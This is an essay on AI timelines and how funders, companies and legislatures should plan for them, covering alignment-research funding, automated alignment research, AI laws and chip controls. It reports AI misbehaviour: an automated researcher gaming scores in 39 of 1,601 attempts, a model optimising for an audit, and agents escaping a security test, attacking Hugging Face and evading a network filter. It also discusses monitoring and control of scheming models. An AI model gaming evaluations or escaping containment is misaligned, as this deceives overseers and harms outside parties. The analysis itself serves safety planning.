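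A reader called jacob_cannell was less optimistic about theory if AI is near. He pointed out that scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with aircraft, and by then it was too late to influence the design through theory. He argued that if AI is less than ten years away, it is probably unwise to begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years. He thought someone who expects AI within five years should move towards engineering.

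### A plan for the next two years

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked what an AI company should do if it believed it would build AI able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, thought this date plausible and could not find a public plan with enough detail. He argued that even people who expect such AI later should have a plan if they give this scenario more than a 10% chance.

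His plan assumes no major breakthroughs, so researchers have only improved versions of the tools they had in 2025. It also assumes that governments sign no major treaties and that AI keeps the same basic design. At a minimum, the company must protect its model from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

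Most of the first layer of the plan could begin at once. AI companies should keep their models' written reasoning readable, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use. They should have other programs check that reasoning and the models' actions for signs of scheming. Simple detectors that monitor a model's internal activity take so little compute that a company could run thousands of them together. Hobbhahn also suggests searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming, which only a company with access to the data could do.

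The plan includes a hedge in case AI models' written reasoning stops being readable or accurate. The main defence would then be control, a set of methods meant to prevent harm even from a model that is scheming. Hobbhahn wants companies to develop both control and the defences that rely on written reasoning, whichever they expect to need.

He compares the plan to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has considered seatbelts or airbags. He also admits the plan is inconsistent in places, since a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning. The post is a good guide to what to do first, but someone who funded only the items on it would be betting that AI will arrive before better methods could be ready.

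### Projects that funders call too slow

Benson-Tilsen complains that funders have made the opposite choice too easily. Several have told him that they won't support reprogenetics, which uses genetic methods to give future children particular traits, because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. He wants to use reprogenetics to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. He suggests that the funders' objection might be coherent if they see a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, but that they should decide differently if the chance is 40%.

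For a project that takes 20 years, the first figure leaves a 10% chance of finishing in time and the second leaves 60%, so the project's expected value is six times as high under the second. The forum comment *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* treats the question of whether the chance of AGI by 2050 is one third or two thirds as much less important, because the difference only doubles the value of a project finishing in 2050. A factor of two matters for a grant the funder was nearly indifferent about, while a factor of six could change the ranking of a whole list of grants.

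Even so, the funders may be right about this project. One critic told Benson-Tilsen that more intelligent people might simply build AI sooner. He answered that alignment demands more ability than building AI does, because it is much harder to tell whether an alignment method has worked. If the critic is right, a longer timeline doesn't make the project worthwhile. Postponing it would also do fairly little harm, since on Ord's curve, starting a 30-year project five years late lowers its chance of finishing in time from 29% to 26%.

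### When to spend the money

Funders also have to decide how much to spend now and how much to keep. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, and anything left over earns a return. A stripped-down version with research alone has three parts:

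yearly change in money = r × M − x

yearly change in research = x^0.3

chance of success if AI arrives now = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R − R₀)))

M is the money, r the rate of return, x the yearly spending and R the research done so far. R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The computer searches for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success across all the dates on which AI might arrive.

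Because of the exponent 0.3, doubling the spending in a year produces only 23% more research, so the same money produces more research if it is spread over several years. The chance of early arrival is a reason to spend sooner, since money still unspent at that point does little good. The third equation gives an S-shaped curve, on which the first research achieves little, the next part achieves a great deal, and the last part again achieves little.

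The full model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook gave each of his estimates at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more". With those estimates, the best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund per year, was roughly:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

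If the problem is hard and AI is near, the funder spends quickly because there will be no later chance. If AI is far away, spending now hardly changes the chance of success on a hard problem, so the funder saves until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money raises that chance steeply. When Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. At the time, the funders were spending at most about 3%.

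How much to spend also depends on how much of the research must be done in sequence. Spending should be higher if research becomes easier to divide among people as it advances, but also if research becomes more of a bottleneck. Cook and Corlouer found the second result surprising and left it for later work.

A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes was much too high. The reader also wondered whether another finding refuted a second version of the model, in which effort peaks after the single most likely date for AI. A peak that late can make sense, because holding back resources can still be worthwhile while the community's resources grow faster than the yearly chance of AI falls.

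Several inputs are now out of date. Cook noted a Metaculus median of 2040, but by October 2026 the median was November 2030. That date is only four years away, half the wait in the model's shortest scenario, and a shorter wait favours faster spending. But $17 billion of the roughly $32 billion that Cook counted in the wider community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within three weeks of publication. Without his fortune, the growth that Cook put at 21% a year would have been 6% or 7%. In the model, a smaller fund and slower growth both favour saving more, so the calculation would have to be run again to show how far the best rate has moved.

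The date itself is worth knowing. In an extension of the model, Cook estimated that a funder who had been almost certain of medium timelines would gain 40% by switching to the best plan for short ones. A funder should spend at different rates depending on whether there are 10 years left or 30, even if Wentworth is right that a researcher should do much the same work in both cases.

The model also treats alignment research and AI's abilities as independent. That was a reasonable simplification in 2022, but AI can now do some of the research.

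### AI systems that do alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. (Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic.)

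For each fault, five copies of the AI worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method could not score well by fixing only part of the problem. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The AI could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

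The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the score on a test the AI wasn't told about. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The AI beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. It cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

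Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. They also found that giving the AI a human idea to start from made no detectable difference. That comparison was fairer, since both sides could iterate.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, against 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that audit score, so the comparison is weak evidence about faults the audit does not cover.

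For faults like these, AI has cut the search for a fix from months to days, but that speed depends on quick experiments. Five copies of the AI sharing 150 attempts need about 15 hours of training if each attempt takes half an hour. If each took a week, because the fault appeared only during long tasks, the same work would take 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect slow experiments to hold back alignment research more than work on AI's abilities, where feedback is easier to get.

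Extra AI copies help least with serial work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and coordinating their work. In Soares's example, a million copies working at human speed would still need 25 years. Copies that could do the same thinking ten times as fast would need 2.5 years, provided someone could tell whether their theory was right.

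Checking the work may be the hardest part of automating alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that AIs doing this research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and that humans judge unreliably, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more powerful system. If developers train an AI to win human approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones humans miss.

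Combining results is also risky. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they all share a false assumption that hides the fault, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, researchers correct such errors over time, but a developer who wrongly trusts a powerful AI may not get the chance to.

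Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests partly to avoid this problem. They still caught the AI cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. It usually did so by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

The prospect of AI doing research gives funders a reason to postpone some work and hurry other work. If an AI will be able to find a fix in two days in 2028, spending a year on it now helps only if the fix is needed before then. But somebody has to build the tests beforehand, because an automated researcher needs them to define its goal. Methods for checking AI's arguments also have to exist before people rely on those arguments. Unfinished theory keeps some value too, if AI can continue it.

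How much alignment research can wait depends on how long people will have between the arrival of AI that can do it and the arrival of far more powerful AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), considering the interests of people alive today, finds that under many assumptions it would be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. AI could do a great deal of alignment research during such a pause. Soares expects the time between the two arrivals to be a handful of years at most, if people are lucky, and doubts that this is enough for the serial work. Anyone who postpones research until AI can do it is also betting that the pause will happen.

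### Dividing ten grants

Suppose a funder has ten equal grants to award this year and chooses among the five kinds of work in the lead-time table. Assume that each kind does the same good if it finishes in time, that unfinished work is worth nothing, and that four grants to one kind achieve twice as much as one. The value of n grants is then:

chance of finishing in time × √n

The funder awards the grants one at a time, each to the kind of work where it adds the most. The last column uses the average of the two forecasts.

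| Kind of work | Grants on Ord's forecast | Grants on Kokotajlo's forecast | Grants on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing techniques | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| New methods | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training researchers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foundational theory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raising human intelligence | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The split in the last column comes within 1% of the best possible result, whichever forecast is right. Putting all ten grants into existing techniques would lose about 41% under Ord's forecast and 29% under Kokotajlo's. The funder can therefore choose most of the grants without deciding which forecast to believe.

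The four grants for existing techniques could pay for work on Hobbhahn's list, such as monitoring and control. AI can increasingly search for new training methods by itself, so at least one of the three grants for new methods should go to building tests, and another to developing ways to check AI's research. The theory grant should favour someone who writes up partial results clearly enough for another person or an AI to continue the work.

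The most finely balanced decision is whether to support Benson-Tilsen's kind of project. On the average forecast, it deserves a grant, with the money taken from the fourth grant for existing techniques, if its success would do about 1.3 times as much good as success in the other kinds of work. On Kokotajlo's forecast, its success would have to do more than twice as much good. Someone who thinks only much more intelligent people can solve alignment will put the figure far above both thresholds, but anyone who expects such people to speed up AI instead should refuse the grant on any forecast.

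## Choosing policies when the deadline is unknown

A funder can divide next year's grants differently if forecasts change. A legislature has less freedom, because it has to write a start date into each law and may need years to amend it. If AI takes over AI research before a legal duty starts, the duty comes too late to affect how that happens. Choosing a start date is therefore a bet on timelines, even if nobody in the debate mentions them.

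### Start dates as bets

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for AI used in areas such as hiring and lending were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the postponement from a larger package so that it would take effect before the old deadline.

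New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The largest developers must register with an Illinois state agency from January 2027 and publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks from January 2028. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

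The table shows the chance that AI arrives before each date, according to two forecasts from March 2026. Greenblatt gave fully automated AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years (by about September 2028). Ord gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years (by about March 2029). The calculation spreads each chance evenly over the months, which probably overstates the figures for the earliest dates.

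| Duty | Start date | AI arrives first, Greenblatt | AI arrives first, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 9% | 3% |
| EU duties for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 18% | 6% |
| Illinois audits | 1 January 2028 | 19% | 6% |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 24% | 8% |
| Illinois agency's first report | 1 January 2029 | 27% | 9% |

The columns differ partly because they use different thresholds. Neither event had happened by the start of December 2026, which lowers the remaining chances, to about 17% and 6% for August 2028.

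These figures make the EU's bet look more dangerous than it is. Rules on hiring software would do little to stop an AI from escaping human control, and the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Illinois dates matter more because the audits there cover catastrophic risk, including risk from models that a company uses only internally.

The benefits also come some time after the start date. An Illinois developer that hires its first auditor in 2028 may not have a report to publish until late that year. The state agency has until January 2029 to recommend changes to the law, and any amendment would take longer.

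Postponing a duty can still be right if the extra time produces better rules. Let s be the original start date, d the length of the delay, and q the fraction by which the delay improves the rules. F is again the chance that AI has arrived by a given date. Postponing pays if:

(1 + q) × (1 − F(s + d)) > 1 − F(s)

For the EU's 16-month delay to the first group of duties, q has to exceed about 17% on Greenblatt's forecast and 5% on Ord's. Sixteen months of preparation could plausibly achieve that. But a legislature can often start with a modest duty and strengthen it later, in which case the delay gains nothing. During the delay, a job applicant rejected by a faulty program lacks the protection the duties would have given her.

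The length of a law can also be a bet on when AI will arrive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that two members of the House of Representatives drafted in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If the three years began in January 2027, the chance of AI arriving during them would be about 33% on Greenblatt's forecast and 12% on Ord's.

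Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, told a conference in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI." An industry representative on the same panel wanted one national standard because companies struggle to follow conflicting state rules. That difficulty is real, but if states can't act, the federal standard has to be good enough for whatever happens in those three years. By November, Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors of the federal preemption bill, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

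### Rules that start when AI reaches a certain ability

A legislature or company that doesn't want to guess a date can tie a duty to AI capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment names a capability to test for and a safeguard that must be in place if a model has it. The developer promises to delay any such model until the safeguard is ready.

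Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that determined users could not get this help and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development earlier, when tests showed that the model was close to having this ability.

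People who disagree about when an AI capability will arrive can support the same commitment to adopt safeguards once tests detect it. Someone who thinks the capability is a year away expects the safeguards within a year, while someone who thinks it is thirty years away expects the commitment to require little more than the tests.

Good tests are hard to design. Ideally, researchers would compare how well novices could make such a weapon with and without the AI's help, but nobody can safely run that experiment. Developers mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near. With a wider buffer, developers will more often have to adopt safeguards before they need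 them.

In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation. He admits that the worst risks may be ones nobody has thought of, for which there would be no test. Some safeguards would still help, such as strong security, which keeps a model out of the wrong hands whatever it turns out to be able to do.

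He also warned against relying on voluntary commitments for long, because companies would be competing for large commercial opportunities. He hoped outside auditors and regulation would take over, perhaps within about two years. Illinois passed its audit law almost on that schedule, though the audits come later.

### How the commitments have fared

When Karnofsky wrote, both Anthropic and OpenAI had policies that could require them to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

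Karnofsky had suggested a similar exception, which he called an escape clause, that would let a company stop keeping its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. But AI Futures Project now estimates that the leading company is at most two months ahead, so an exception for close races could apply almost all the time.

OpenAI paused more than once in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is close to how an if-then commitment should work, since a possible capability led to stricter controls and a pause.

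Other pauses followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause covering most work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites.

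These pauses are evidence that a leading company will stop valuable work, at least for a few weeks. But an incident is a late trigger for a pause, because the safeguards have already failed. The company could recover from the failures of 2026, but it may not be able to recover from one involving a far more capable AI.

People can get used to a capability before anyone acts on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020: pause if AI seems to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. AI has since done this or come close, so the post argues that companies should now pause. With hindsight, anyone can pick triggers that AI has already met. One supporter of triggers has argued that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have given up many chances for useful alignment research while preventing almost no catastrophic risk. Still, ordinary research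 papers now report behaviour that would have alarmed many people in 2020, so a trigger needs a precise threshold and preferably a tester outside the company.

The Illinois law requires each large developer to define its own capability thresholds and safeguards and to comply with them, which makes its if-then commitments legally binding. But the developer can rewrite those commitments as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the law does not require a pause. A company could therefore make the change that Anthropic made in February without breaking the law.

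A fixed date and a trigger can cover for each other. Suppose a law is due to start in August 2028 and would work if it were in force. On Greenblatt's March forecast, it starts in time in 76% of cases. Suppose also that tests would detect the dangerous capability 80% of the time and that companies would then keep their commitments 60% of the time, so a trigger alone would work in 48% of cases. A law that starts on the fixed date or at the trigger, whichever comes first, would work in about 88% of cases:

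0.76 + 0.24 × 0.48 = 0.88

The figures for the trigger are invented, but the combination still reaches 80% if companies keep their commitments only one time in five. The main drawback is that a false alarm would make companies comply early.

### Chip export controls

Some policies help if transformative AI comes early but do harm if it comes late. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. If transformative AI comes soon, the controls should leave China with less computing power when it matters most. But Ord warns in his Forethought essay that by 2035, Chinese companies will have had 13 years to get good at making their own chips, and the controls will have given them a strong reason to do so. He adds that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

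Defenders of the controls usually reply that China was already trying to make its own chips. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, so the controls may have changed its goals less than Ord suggests. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, which slows the industry he expects to grow. This reply is good for the machines but weaker for finished chips, because a ban on Nvidia's products gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to compete for.

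Suppose the controls do good if AI comes before 2035 and harm if it comes later. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives roughly a 70% chance of arrival before 2035, so the controls are worth having unless the late harm is more than 2.3 times the early benefit (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Ord's forecast gives roughly 40%, which lowers the limit to about two thirds of the early benefit. Two officials who agree about the controls' effects could therefore disagree about whether to keep them because they accept different forecasts.

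American policy on selling AI chips to China has moved back and forth. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. In November the government issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and members of Congress pushed for a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

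Changing course like this could be worse than sticking with either policy. Whenever sales resume, China gets computing power it could use if AI comes early, while the threat of another ban still gives it a reason to build its own industry. A permanent ban avoids that problem but would stay in force long after the forecasts that justified it were out of date. Congress could instead require a review of Chinese chipmakers' progress every two years. The review would have to come before they caught up, because lifting the ban afterwards would not undo their progress.

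### Moving the date

All these policies prepare for the event without changing when it is likely to happen. Governments and companies can also try to delay it by slowing AI development. If they succeed, later dates become more likely.

The reader of Ord's essay who wanted more work on slowing AI down argued that the sooner AI comes, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time. He leaned towards a pause even if AI might come late, though he was less sure then.

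If AI arrived two years later, a five-year alignment research project would have the same chance of finishing in time as a three-year project has now. Its chance would rise from 45% to 69% on Kokotajlo's curve, and from 79% to 90% on Ord's. Delay is therefore worth more to people who expect AI soon. It also helps every project at once, so a campaign for delay could compete with direct research even if it had a small chance of success.

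The extra time helps less if only cautious companies slow down, because careless ones may take the lead. Progress may also speed up after a pause if companies keep adding computing power during it. A two-year delay would leave the date as uncertain as before, so planners would still need to hedge.

Some of the people building AI now want to slow down. In July 2026 employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Evaluators alone do not slow progress, though industry coordination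 and international cooperation could if rivals and governments agreed to them.

The American government has refused. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord he signed that month with six technology companies is a voluntary pledge by the companies to regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*.

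The November elections may change what Congress is willing to pass. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Lau and colleagues also describe a business leaders' group's proposal to let the government halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. But Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Unless he changes his mind or dozens of Republicans vote with the Democrats, Congress is unlikely to slow AI down by law before his term ends in January 2029.

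In March, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would arrive by then. In those cases, a delay would have to come mainly from AI companies, state governments and other countries. In case AI arrives later, Congress and its advisers could spend the next two years drafting the legal powers for a slowdown and training people to check that companies comply. The next president could then use both without waiting years for them.
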